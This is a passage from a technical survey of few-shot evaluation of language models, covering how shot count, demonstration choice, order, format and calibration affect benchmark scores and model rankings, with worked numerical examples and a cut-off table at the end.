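Chen and colleagues chose shot counts to bring out differences between models, and with six demonstrations, scores did vary widely across the group. But the ranking was strange, with the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama scoring 37.5% and the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA scoring zero. The gap reflects how strongly each model was biased toward a wrong label, so it shouldn't be read as a difference in the ability to learn a rule. A wide spread of scores is therefore not enough to show that a task measures that ability.

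The wording of the prompt also mattered at six shots. When Chen and colleagues replaced "Input" and "Output" with "Question" and "Answer", the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose from 0% to 42% on one half of the task and overtook the smaller model, which had been slightly ahead. This reversal is an exception to their conclusion that wording hardly affects the relative results of different models. With 24 demonstrations, every wording gave at least 97%.

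Extra demonstrations help much less on tasks where scores stay near the floor because the model lacks the skill. In another ICLEval task, the model counts how often direction words occur in a list. With two possible directions, Llama 2 7B improved from 37% at four shots to 57% at 16, and the 13B model improved from 50% to 83%. The gap grew from 13 points to 27, though each score comes from only about 30 questions. With four possible directions, the 7B model fell from 7% to zero, while the 13B model rose from 7% to 10%. The demonstrations showed the required output equally clearly in both versions, but the four-direction version required more counting than the models could manage.

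### Why demonstrations may leave MMLU at chance

MMLU was in the noise-level group of the Mosaic study, so adding demonstrations did not lift scores clearly above chance for models of that size. A likely reason is that many small models, like Falcon-7B on ARC-Easy, cannot connect an option with its letter. Five demonstrations make it clear that a letter comes next, but to learn the connection from a demonstration that ends in "C", the model has to recognise that the third option was correct and that C is its label. A model that can't do this can still copy the format while choosing its letters for some other reason.

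A model that always answers A will be right whenever the key is A, which is about a quarter of the time. If training teaches it more history or chemistry but it still always answers A, its score will not change. If a later checkpoint switches to C, the score may move a little, but only because the key doesn't have exactly as many Cs as As.

Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with seven billion parameters each, and their results show how much information this can hide. The table compares standard MMLU with a cloze version on these models. Monotonicity is the rank correlation between score and training time.

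| | Standard MMLU | Cloze MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Mean final score | 25.9% | 37.5% |
| Average standard deviation between training runs | 0.57 points | 0.22 points |
| Monotonicity | 0.09 | 0.95 |

The models steadily improved at the subject matter, but their scores on standard MMLU barely reflected it. Scoring by the probability of an answer instead of counting correct choices raised the standard version's monotonicity only to 0.15. Both versions included demonstrations, so the experiment shows that scores can stay at the floor even with demonstrations when another formulation would raise them. Because it varied the formulation and not the shot count, it cannot show how scores on standard MMLU would have changed with more or fewer demonstrations.

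As on ARC-Challenge, the order reverses for stronger models. Madaan and colleagues also trained a 13-billion-parameter model, whose standard MMLU score jumped at about 800 billion tokens and was higher than its cloze score from then on. The fully trained Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% on the standard version and 60.6% on the cloze version. Across 70 models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.92, so the cloze version still seems a reasonable early guide to the standard one.

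*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) ties this kind of jump to training loss, the model's average error in predicting text. MMLU scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, and then began to rise.

Near such a threshold, a single training run can be misleading. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers reset the last layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B to random values 80 times and continued training each copy on a mixture containing 10% MMLU data. The copies' MMLU scores fell into two clusters, while larger models learned the task reliably from the same data. The setting is artificial, but the result is a reason not to read too much into the exact point at which one model starts to score above the floor.

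### Training a model for the test format

If the format is the obstacle, training on the format should remove it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, using 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They first scored the models on MMLU with five demonstrations. Every Pythia model scored at chance, so it was impossible to tell whether the larger ones were any better.

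They then fine-tuned all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. Many older models that had scored at chance gained ten points or more. Before this training, Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 had scored very differently for the same amount of pretraining compute, but afterwards their scores were similar.

To measure when models leave the floor, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted this equation:

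A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute and r is the chance level. Extra compute doesn't affect accuracy below the take-off point c, but above it accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute at a rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the accuracy advantage of newer models at equal compute.

With five demonstrations, the older models' accuracy on MMLU took off at about 10²² FLOPs, roughly the scale of the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, it took off at 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia, revealing differences between much smaller models. The R² of a linear fit between accuracy and the logarithm of compute also rose from 0.63 to 0.95.

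The take-off point varies between models. By the usual formula, the longest Mosaic run used 2.7 × 10²² FLOPs and was still at chance on MMLU. The 13-billion-parameter model trained by Madaan and colleagues jumped at about 6 × 10²² FLOPs. Differences in training data may explain some of the variation, since a corpus with more exam-style text gives a model more practice with lettered options.

Practice with a test's format can also distort comparisons between models. In a study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, newer models initially outscored older ones with the same compute by about seven points on MMLU. After all the models received the same fine-tuning, the difference was small and not statistically significant. The newer models' lead also disappeared without fine-tuning when the researchers used the cloze version of MMLU. Newer models had no significant advantage on the cloze versions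 of ARC Challenge and HellaSwag either, but one appeared when the researchers rewrote those tests as lettered multiple-choice questions. This suggests that much of the newer models' lead came from skill with the multiple-choice format.

A task that separates models well may therefore mislead a developer who is choosing training data. One corpus could produce higher five-shot MMLU scores than another because it contains more multiple-choice questions, even if models learn no more about the subjects from it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the success of supposedly high-quality corpora, including the best one in the DataComp-LM project. The filter for that corpus used a dataset made for tuning assistants as its example of good text.

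Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, argue that giving every model the same task training before testing it should be a default part of benchmarking. This takes more work than adding demonstrations, and suitable training data does not exist for every task. The benchmark then measures how good a model becomes after training, which is useful for a base model that a developer will tune anyway but less useful for predicting how the model behaves as it is.

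Fine-tuning can also help developers interpret a score that is still at the floor. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses models of several sizes, and intermediate checkpoints of each, whose few-shot scores on MMLU and GSM8K have not yet begun to rise. It fine-tunes them on the task and uses the results to predict when the few-shot scores will improve.

### Demonstrations and inverse scaling

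Before the Mosaic study, researchers had already seen demonstrations change the direction of a scaling trend. McKenzie and colleagues' Inverse Scaling Prize received 99 submissions and gave awards to 11 tasks on which larger models generally did worse. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters on these tasks in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. The largest was trained with more than four times as much compute as any model in the original contest.

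With the original prompts, scores on four of the eleven tasks still fell with model size. One task improved steadily, and the other six were U-shaped, with scores falling at first and then recovering in larger models. Wei and colleagues then added one randomly chosen demonstration to each prompt. Of the four tasks with falling scores, three became U-shaped and one became flat. The 540-billion-parameter model scored higher on all four with the demonstration than without it.

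Wei and colleagues' tentative explanation is that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. One contest task asks the model to complete "A beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon". A small model may be unable to handle the format, so it guesses. A medium-sized one may recognise that beagles are dogs but overlook the "not", so it scores below chance. An even larger model can account for the "not". A demonstration could help by showing an answer that is right for the real task and wrong for the distractor, although they did not test this mechanism directly.

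A U-shaped task is only a partial improvement for ranking models, because it still puts small and medium-sized models in the wrong order. With one demonstration, the largest PaLM model did worse than the smallest, or not much better, on six of the ten tasks that were U-shaped or flat. A U shape on a single task is also weak evidence, because a quarter of all possible orderings of four scores fall and then rise. The largest model's improvement on all four tasks is more convincing.

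When written reasoning was added to the demonstration, performance on four tasks improved steadily with model size. On Modus Tollens, however, it brought PaLM models of every size close to 100% accuracy, so the task could no longer separate them.

Demonstrations can also cause inverse scaling when they are correct but misleading. In a contest task called Hindsight Neglect, the model reads about a bet and must judge from the odds whether taking it was a good decision. In the demonstrations, every good bet won and every bad bet lost, so they fit both a rule based on the odds and a simpler rule based on the outcome. In the test question, a good bet loses or a bad one wins. A model that is better at finding patterns may learn the outcome rule and get the question wrong, while a weaker model guesses and is right half the time. McKenzie and colleagues found inverse scaling on this task, but the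 trend became U-shaped when Wei and colleagues included the largest PaLM model.

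## How the choice and order of examples add noise

The demonstrations in Hindsight Neglect were misleading by design. Correct demonstrations drawn at random can also move a model's score by several points, depending on which ones the evaluator draws and their order.

### Three biases towards particular answers

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, studied this noise in GPT-2 and GPT-3. In SST-2, one of their tests, a model labels sentences from film reviews Positive or Negative. With one demonstration of each label, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 88.5%. Swapping the two demonstrations lowered the score to 51.3%, about chance. With four demonstrations, changing only their order could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

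Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three biases. One of them, majority label bias, is a tendency to give the answer that appears most often in the demonstrations. It also affects tasks without a fixed list of labels. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in its prompt, although a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time.

Recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers that appear near the end of the prompt. When the prompt had three Positive demonstrations followed by one Negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of reviews Negative, so the last demonstration influenced it more than the three before it.

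Common token bias is a preference for label names that were common in pretraining, so it doesn't require any demonstrations. When GPT-3 sorted DBPedia texts into 14 equally frequent topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the topics, how often it chose a label had a correlation of 0.67 with how common the label's name is. This bias can lower a score, but it doesn't explain why two demonstration sets with the same label names give different scores.

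With a single demonstration, the majority label and the most recent label are the same. Suppose one demonstration multiplies the odds of its label by five, regardless of the test review. The table shows the probability of Positive for three invented reviews.

| Review | Correct label | Without the bias | After one Positive demonstration | After one Negative demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Positive | 80% | 95% | 44% |
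| B | Negative | 40% | 77% | 12% |
| C | Negative | 20% | 56% | 5% |

The model chooses Positive whenever it gives that label a probability above 50%, so it gives all three reviews the label of the demonstration. If it did this throughout a balanced test, it would score 50% with either demonstration. But review A has the highest probability of Positive in every column and review C the lowest, so the model can still tell the reviews apart, and only the cut-off is in the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues found a real prompt like this, where moving the cut-off from 50% to 68% gave an accuracy of 94%.

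They also found that GPT-3 often scored lower with one demonstration than with none because it kept repeating that demonstration's label. Barton suggested the same explanation for the one-shot results on StrategyQA.

### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration, a correction that estimates and removes a given prompt's bias without extra labelled data.

1. Keep the demonstrations as they are, but replace the test input with text that has no content, such as "N/A".
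2. Record the probability the model gives each label. An unbiased model would give them all the same probability.
3. For each real test input, divide each label's probability by the value from step 2.
4. Choose the label with the largest result.

If D is the demonstration set, x the test input and y a label, the chosen answer is

ŷ = argmax over y of p(y | D, x) / p(y | D, "N/A")

With one of their two-shot prompts, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being Positive and therefore 38.2% of being Negative. Suppose it then gives a real review 55% for Positive. Without calibration, the answer is Positive. With calibration, the two results are

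Positive: 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89

Negative: 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18

so the answer is Negative. With two labels, calibration simply moves the cut-off for Positive from 50% to 61.8%. In the invented table, if the model would give "N/A" 50% without the bias, it would give 83% after the Positive demonstration and 17% after the Negative one. Using those values as cut-offs gives all three reviews their correct labels in both cases.

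Contextual calibration is similar to the cloze correction that divides an answer's probability by its probability after "Answer:" alone, but it keeps the demonstrations in the prompt, so each set of demonstrations gets its own correction.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method with five random demonstration sets per task. On four-shot SST-2, it raised the mean accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 59.1% to 79.9%. The standard deviation between sets only fell from 10.2 points to 7.8, so the scores still depended heavily on which set was used.

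Calibration applies the same shift to every test input, so it can't help if the model's label probabilities hardly respond to the input. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) reports nine such conditions, and in eight of them every calibration method it tested failed to fix the problem. Labels with several tokens also need a length correction, which *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) applies before calibrating.

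Label bias can also enter through grading when a benchmark uses a second language model as a judge, with a few graded answers in its prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) finds that the labels on those answers bias the judge toward higher scores.

### Order and format in older models

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orders of four SST-2 demonstrations, two with each label, on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others close to 50%. Most of the bad orders led the model to choose one label far too often, which fits the biases that Zhao and colleagues described. However, scores still varied a lot between orders after contextual calibration.

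Larger models were more stable on some tasks. Across several demonstration sets and orders, the standard deviation on SST-2 was 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 0.6 for the largest version. On Subj, which separates subjective sentences from objective ones, the largest version still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points. To save money, Lu and colleagues tested the largest version with only two demonstration sets and 12 orders, so both of its figures are rough.

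They also found that a good order for one model could be a bad one for another. One order gave 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-parameter version. The rank correlation of the 24 orders between the GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters was only 0.05. A correlation from 24 items is imprecise, but strong agreement would very likely have produced a much higher value.

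Even the punctuation around the demonstrations can change a model's score. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the demonstrations and their order the same but varied details such as capital letters, spaces and the separator after "Answer". They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks, with Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models. The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest gap for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was 76 points.

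The gap between the highest and lowest scores isn't directly comparable with a standard deviation. For ten draws from a normal distribution, the expected gap is about 3.1 standard deviations, so a gap of 7.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 2.4 points.

The format could also change which model scored higher. When one of the two larger Llama 2 models beat the other by at least two points in one format, it lost by at least two points in another format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions. Testing more questions in one format would therefore have made an evaluator more confident without settling which model was better.

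### Measurements on newer models

These findings come from models that are now several generations old. Li, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer models in *Order Matters* (2025), using 500 test questions from each of eight benchmarks. For each benchmark, they drew ten sets of demonstrations and tested each set in ten orders. They measured how much accuracy varied when only the order changed, and how much it varied when the demonstrations changed but the ordering rule stayed the same.

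| Model | Standard deviation from order (points) | Standard deviation from choice of demonstrations (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.23 | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.19 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 1B | 1.84 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.34 | 1.98 |

Averaged over all models and tasks, the standard deviation was 1.97 points for order and 2.25 for choice. An evaluator who draws one set at random and leaves it in a random order gets noise from both, which implies a combined standard deviation between 2.3 and 3 points. That is far less than the ten points Zhao and colleagues saw on SST-2, though the tasks and shot counts also differ. It is still large compared with the one- or two-point gaps that developers often care about.

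Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are somewhat more stable. The Qwen models fit this pattern, but Llama 3 8B varied more than the 1B version. GPT-5 nano was also more sensitive to order than most of the small open models.

Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, found much larger differences between models. They tested five small instruction-tuned models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, using ten demonstration sets for each shot count. At each model's best setting, the 95% confidence interval for mean accuracy ranged from ±0.17 points for Gemma 2 9B on one dataset to ±4.1 for Llama 3.2 3B on another. With ten sets, these intervals imply standard deviations across sets of about 0.24 and 5.7 points, roughly 1.4 times the half-widths. A noise estimate from one model can therefore be badly wrong for another.

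The label of a single demonstration also matters. On MNLI, which has three equally common labels, Dikaios and colleagues measured how far the mix of predicted labels was from the correct mix. For the two to match, 26% of Llama 3.2's predictions would have needed a different label when the prompt had no demonstrations. This figure was 28% with one "entailment" demonstration, but 61% with one "neutral" demonstration. Gemma 2's figure rose only from 1% with no demonstrations to 12% with a "neutral" one, and the label had no statistically significant effect on Mistral 7B's performance. The measure doesn't show which label the models predicted more often, so it can't confirm that they were repeating the demonstration's label.

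Recency bias may persist inside newer models even when average scores hide it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traces how small open models retrieve labels from their demonstrations. Some attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, give more weight to late demonstrations, while other components cancel the effect. When the researchers disabled 24 of the cancelling components, the model favoured whichever label came last. With all of them working, reordering 12 demonstrations left the average margin between labels unchanged but moved the margin by more than one nat on half of the individual prompts. A shift of that size multiplies or divides the odds by at least 2.7, which can change the model's answer.

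Adding demonstrations makes order matter less on some tasks. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) measured accuracy with five random orders of the same demonstrations. With many demonstrations, accuracy varied little on classification tasks but remained unstable on reasoning tasks whose demonstrations included worked solutions.

With chat models, evaluators must also choose whether to put the examples in the system message, which contains general instructions, or the user message, which contains the question. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, tested ten open models on eight tasks, placing the same block of five examples at the start or end of each message. Averaged over the models, accuracy on four multiple-choice and classification tasks was highest with the examples at the start of the system message.

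The least stable arrangement put the demonstrations after the question, at the end of the user message. Few evaluators would do this, so comparing the two positions before the question is more relevant. On MNLI, moving the demonstrations from the start of the user message to the start of the system message changed over 20% of Llama 3 3B's predictions and fewer than 10% of Llama 3 70B's. The best position also depended on the model. On ARC, the smaller models did best with the demonstrations at the start of the system message, but the largest Qwen model did slightly better with them at the end of the user message.

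### Splitting a score into its parts

How much this variation matters for comparing models depends on whether it affects them equally. The score of model m with demonstration set s can be written as

score = Aₘ + Bₛ + Cₘₛ + Eₘ

Aₘ is the model's ability on the task, meaning its average score over all the demonstration sets the evaluator might have used. Bₛ is the effect the set has on every model's score, so it is negative for a set that lowers all the scores. Cₘₛ is the interaction, meaning the extra amount by which this set raises or lowers this particular model's score. Eₘ is the remaining noise, such as the change in score between neighbouring checkpoints. *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits scores in a similar way to study the software that surrounds a model in medical tests.

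If two models, 1 and 2, use the same set, the difference between their scores is

(A₁ − A₂) + (C₁ₛ − C₂ₛ) + (E₁ − E₂)

The shared effect Bₛ has cancelled, but the interaction hasn't.

Suppose B, C and E are independent, with standard deviations of 3, 1.5 and 1 points. Variances (squared standard deviations) add, and each model contributes its own share to the variance of the difference between their scores. The last column shows how often the worse model would score higher if its ability were two points lower and the errors were normally distributed.

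| Design | Variance of the difference | Standard deviation | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate set for each model | 2 × (3² + 1.5² + 1²) = 24.5 | 4.95 | 34% |
| One shared set | 2 × (1.5² + 1²) = 6.5 | 2.55 | 22% |
| Average over ten shared sets | 2 × (1.5²/10 + 1²) = 2.45 | 1.57 | 10% |

Sharing a set requires no extra evaluations and nearly halves the standard deviation. Using ten shared sets takes ten times as many evaluations and reduces the variance of the interaction to a tenth. It doesn't reduce E, because the evaluator tests the same checkpoint with every set, so any temporary rise or dip at that checkpoint affects all ten scores. Even an unlimited number of sets would leave a standard deviation of 1.41. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the related point that averaging over prompts reduces the variation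 between prompts but not the effect of a scoring method that stays the same throughout.

Sharing helps more when B is larger relative to C. In the example, the scores of two models across many sets would have a correlation of 3² / (3² + 1.5²) = 0.8. Lu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between two GPT-3 models, which suggests that nearly all the variation was interaction, at least for order. If the example had the same total variance but no shared effect, one shared set would give a standard deviation of 4.95, the same as separate sets. Ten shared sets would reduce it to 2.06.

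Recent evidence also points to sizeable interactions between evaluation settings. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks for problems such as false answers and social bias, varying the prompt's wording, the shot count, the scoring method and the randomness of the output. On every benchmark, changing the settings reversed the order of at least one pair of models. On XSTest, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, all six possible rankings of the three models appeared.

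This doesn't give a value for C, because each shot count had only one draw of demonstrations. Some reversals may also come from comparing different scoring methods, which measure different things. To estimate B and C separately, researchers need to test several models on the same demonstration sets and report each model's score on each set. Standard deviations for individual models, like those from Li, Wang and colleagues, combine the two.

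### Smooth but biased training curves

A developer following one training run has good reason to use the same demonstrations at every checkpoint. If each checkpoint got a new set, the difference between two neighbouring scores would have a standard deviation of 4.95 points in the example above, enough to hide a true improvement of one or two points. With a fixed set, B is the same at every checkpoint and C changes little between neighbours, so the standard deviation is only about 1.41 points.

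The resulting curve shows progress with one particular prompt, even though it looks precise. Effect B raises or lowers the whole curve, which doesn't matter if the developer only wants to know whether the score is rising. C is a bigger problem because it can drift as the model changes. In this invented run, the set of examples lowers every score by 3 points and gradually suits the model less. The table leaves out the remaining noise.

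| Checkpoint | Ability (A) | Set effect (B) | Interaction (C) | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | −3 | +1.5 | 38.5 |
| 2 | 42 | −3 | +0.75 | 39.75 |
| 3 | 44 | −3 | 0 | 41 |
| 4 | 46 | −3 | −0.75 | 42.25 |
| 5 | 48 | −3 | −1.5 | 43.5 |

The model's ability rises by 8 points, but its measured score rises by only 5. The score still rises smoothly throughout training, so neither Kendall's correlation nor the noise between final checkpoints would reveal the problem. If a second run on different text had the opposite error, its measured score would rise by 11 points for the same improvement in ability. The developer could then choose the second corpus because its model happened to suit the demonstrations.

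Such a drift is plausible because models don't acquire all parts of in-context learning at once. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* finds that OLMo 2 already tends to copy a repeated label at the earliest checkpoint, while other parts of the mechanism develop later. A prompt with an unlucky mix of labels could therefore affect early and late checkpoints differently.

Averaging each checkpoint's scores over the same ten sets would keep the curve smooth and reduce the bias. The standard deviation of B would fall from 3 points to 0.95, and that of C from 1.5 to 0.47.

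### Averaging over demonstration sets in practice

To address the problem, HELM, a large collection of benchmarks from Stanford, runs every test question with each of three demonstration sets and averages the scores. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2024), by Perlitz and colleagues, used HELM's published results for 37 models to examine whether this is the best use of the computation.

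Perlitz and colleagues compared HELM's method, which runs every question with each of three sets of examples, with drawing question-and-set pairs at random. With a budget of 3,000 model calls, HELM's method covers 1,000 questions, while random pairing could cover up to 3,000, each with one of the three sets. They found that random pairing gave more reliable results for the same number of calls, and that it could save over half the computation without making the results less reliable.

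The likely reason is that asking a question a second time adds less information than asking a new one. At 50% accuracy, the standard error from the choice of questions is 1.6 points with 1,000 questions and 0.9 with 3,000. If a model always gave the same answer to a question whatever the demonstrations, the extra calls in HELM's design would add no information. Random pairing can't show clearly how a model's answer to a particular question changes with the demonstrations, but a benchmark meant only to rank models doesn't need that information.

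Random pairing doesn't make up for having too few sets of demonstrations. Perlitz and colleagues used resampling to estimate how reliable the choices of questions and tasks were, but wrote that three sets were too few to do the same for demonstrations. They expected random pairing to help more with a larger pool. If B has a standard deviation of 3 points, averaging over three sets only reduces it to 1.7. Drawing new demonstrations for every question, as Brown and colleagues did with GPT-3, averages over hundreds of sets, so the result depends much less on any one of them.

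Some recent work uses more sets. *SMELT* (2026), which compares two language model designs on the 22 tasks in the CORE collection, runs each few-shot task with ten random draws of demonstrations. It runs the seven zero-shot tasks once because they have no demonstrations. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, prepared ten sets for each task and shot count and gave the same sets to every model. They also balanced the labels within each set where they could, which limits majority label bias before any averaging. Their standard deviation across sets includes some randomness from the models' outputs because they sampled only one answer for each question and set. Repeating some of the prompts unchanged would show how much of the variation came from the demonstrations.

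## Why accuracy can fall before it rises as examples are added

Averaging over many demonstration sets removes most of the luck from a few-shot score, but the average can still fall when an evaluator adds the first demonstration, then rise as more are added. In the best-known example, Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3's accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, was 76.2% with no demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with 15.

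### GPT-3's scores by shot count

All eight sizes of GPT-3 did worse on LAMBADA with one demonstration than with none. The table shows five of them.

| Parameters | Zero-shot | One-shot | 15-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 54.3% | 47.1% | 40.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 63.6% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| 2.7 billion | 67.1% | 61.1% | 78.1% |
| 13 billion | 72.5% | 69.0% | 81.3% |
| 175 billion | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |

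Accuracy recovered only in the three larger models in the table, which scored about 9 to 11 points higher with 15 demonstrations than with none. The two smaller models did even worse with 15 demonstrations than with one.

Despite the dip, the one-shot scores ranked all eight models in order of size, as the zero-shot scores did. The large models scored highest with 15 examples, but in that setting the 760-million-parameter model (63.2%) scored above the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

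Most of GPT-3's other results showed no dip. On two sets of factual questions, the largest model's accuracy rose from zero-shot to one-shot to few-shot: 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% on TriviaQA, and 14.4%, 25.3% and 41.5% on WebQuestions. On COPA it scored 91%, 87% and 92%, but the development set has only 100 questions, so the dip amounts to four answers. The one-shot dips on HellaSwag, PIQA and RACE-m, a reading test from school exams, were one percentage point or less.

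LAMBADA is the main case to explain, but its zero-shot prompt contained the plain passage, whereas the one-shot and 15-shot prompts used a fill-in-the-blank format. The drop in accuracy from zero-shot to one-shot could come from the format rather than the demonstration, and only a zero-shot test with the same format would settle it. Brown and colleagues suggested that the models need several examples to recognise the pattern.

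Details like these can change LAMBADA scores a lot. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) tested T0, a model tuned on many tasks written as prompts. T0 scored 27.8% in GPT-3's fill-in-the-blank format, and 40.5% in the same format on the version of the dataset that OpenAI had used. That difference is more than three times the size of GPT-3's dip.

### An average dip or an unlucky set

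Brown and colleagues drew new demonstrations for every test question, so the LAMBADA dip is a fall in accuracy averaged over many demonstrations. An evaluator who uses one fixed set can see a dip even when average accuracy doesn't fall. Suppose one demonstration raises accuracy by 2 points on average, but the effect varies between demonstrations with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the effects are normally distributed, a single demonstration will lower the score about 25% of the time. The average effect of ten demonstrations, each tested separately, will be negative only about 2% of the time.

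*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) has a suitable design for detecting real dips in accuracy. It uses the same instruction template at all seven shot counts, from 0 to 32, and averages results over ten demonstration sets. A change in the average therefore can't come from a change of format and is unlikely to come from one bad set.

Average accuracy sometimes falls as demonstrations are added. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Demonstrations Controller for In-Context Learning*, found that more demonstrations did not always help, and that adjusting the number gave a 4.6% relative improvement across ten datasets and ten model sizes. These results show that the best number varies, but they don't explain why it does.

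### In-context learning as inference about a hidden task

One family of explanations treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. The model starts with a probability for each possible task, and each demonstration changes those probabilities. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) worked this out mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Apart from some technical conditions, their argument has four premises.

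1. Every training document has a hidden "concept" that governs how its text continues. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation.
2. The trained model predicts as well as anyone could from such documents, so its predictions must take account of which concept probably produced the text so far.
3. The demonstrations in a prompt all share one concept, and that concept also occurred in training.
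4. Each demonstration gives more evidence for the right concept than the unnatural joins between demonstrations give against it.

The first two premises imply that the model averages over concepts:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all the concepts. Premises 3 and 4 ensure that p(concept | prompt) approaches 1 for the right concept as the number of demonstrations grows. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions then become the best possible. Their theorem covers only the limit of infinitely many demonstrations, so it does not rule out a fall in accuracy as demonstrations are added.

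They also trained small models on about ten million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations and with their length. Demonstrations did not help when a model was trained on a single concept, or when the prompts were based on concepts absent from training. These results fit premises 1 and 3.

In a variant with 12 concepts and more predictable text, accuracy was lower with a few demonstrations than with none, but could recover with more. Xie and colleagues suggested that the prompt's structure was distracting at first, because a list of names and nationalities jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which a normal biography would rarely do. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

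### Retrieving the wrong task

Lin and Lee (2024) explain the dip differently in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*. They distinguish task retrieval, in which demonstrations help a model recognise a task it learned in training, from task learning, in which the model infers a new rule from the demonstrations.

In this mathematical model, the tasks seen in training form groups of similar tasks. Demonstrations change the probabilities assigned to tasks in two ways. Re-weighting changes the probability of each group, and shifting changes the probabilities of tasks within a group. The result is task retrieval when re-weighting has the larger effect and task learning when shifting does.

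If the tasks within each group are very similar, a few demonstrations change how much weight the model gives each group long before they shift the groups themselves much. This helps when the right group gains weight. But if the demonstrations' inputs look like those of another group, the first few can make the model more confident in the wrong task. Many more demonstrations then correct the error through task learning. Lin and Lee call this pattern "early ascent" because the error rises first.

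They illustrate wrong retrieval with GPT-3.5. Their prompt contained an English question about the colour of an apple with its Korean translation, followed by an English question about the colour of a banana. GPT-3.5 replied in Korean that bananas are yellow, instead of translating the question. The model picked the wrong task from a correct demonstration. However, this doesn't show accuracy falling as examples are added, because without the demonstration the model would have had no indication that it should translate.

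### A worked example with two task groups

A one-dimensional version of Lin and Lee's model shows how the dip arises. Each task is a rule of the form label = slope × input, plus noise. Training contained two equally common groups of tasks.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average slope | +1 | −1 |
| Average input | +1 | −1 |

In both groups, the variance is 2 for inputs, 4 for label noise and 0.1 for slopes. All tasks in a group have the same average input.

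Now suppose the true slope is +1 and every input in the prompt, including the test input, is −1. Every label is then −1, which fits group A even though the inputs look like group B.

An input of −1 lies 2 away from group A's average and exactly on group B's. It therefore adds 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 to the log odds of group B. With k demonstrations and one test input, the inputs add k + 1. The labels count in favour of group A, by 2² / [2 × (0.1 + 4/k)], which simplifies to 20k / (k + 40). So

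log odds of B = (k + 1) − 20k / (k + 40)

Meanwhile the labels also shift the model's belief about the slope within group B:

expected slope in B = (k − 40) / (k + 40)

The expected slope in group A stays at +1 because the labels already match it. The model's overall estimate averages the two slopes, weighted by the groups' probabilities. With no demonstrations, the test input alone gives log odds of 1, or a 73% probability, for group B, so the estimate is 0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × (−1) = −0.46.

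| Demonstrations | Probability of B | Expected slope in B | Estimated slope | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | −1 | −0.46 | 2.14 |
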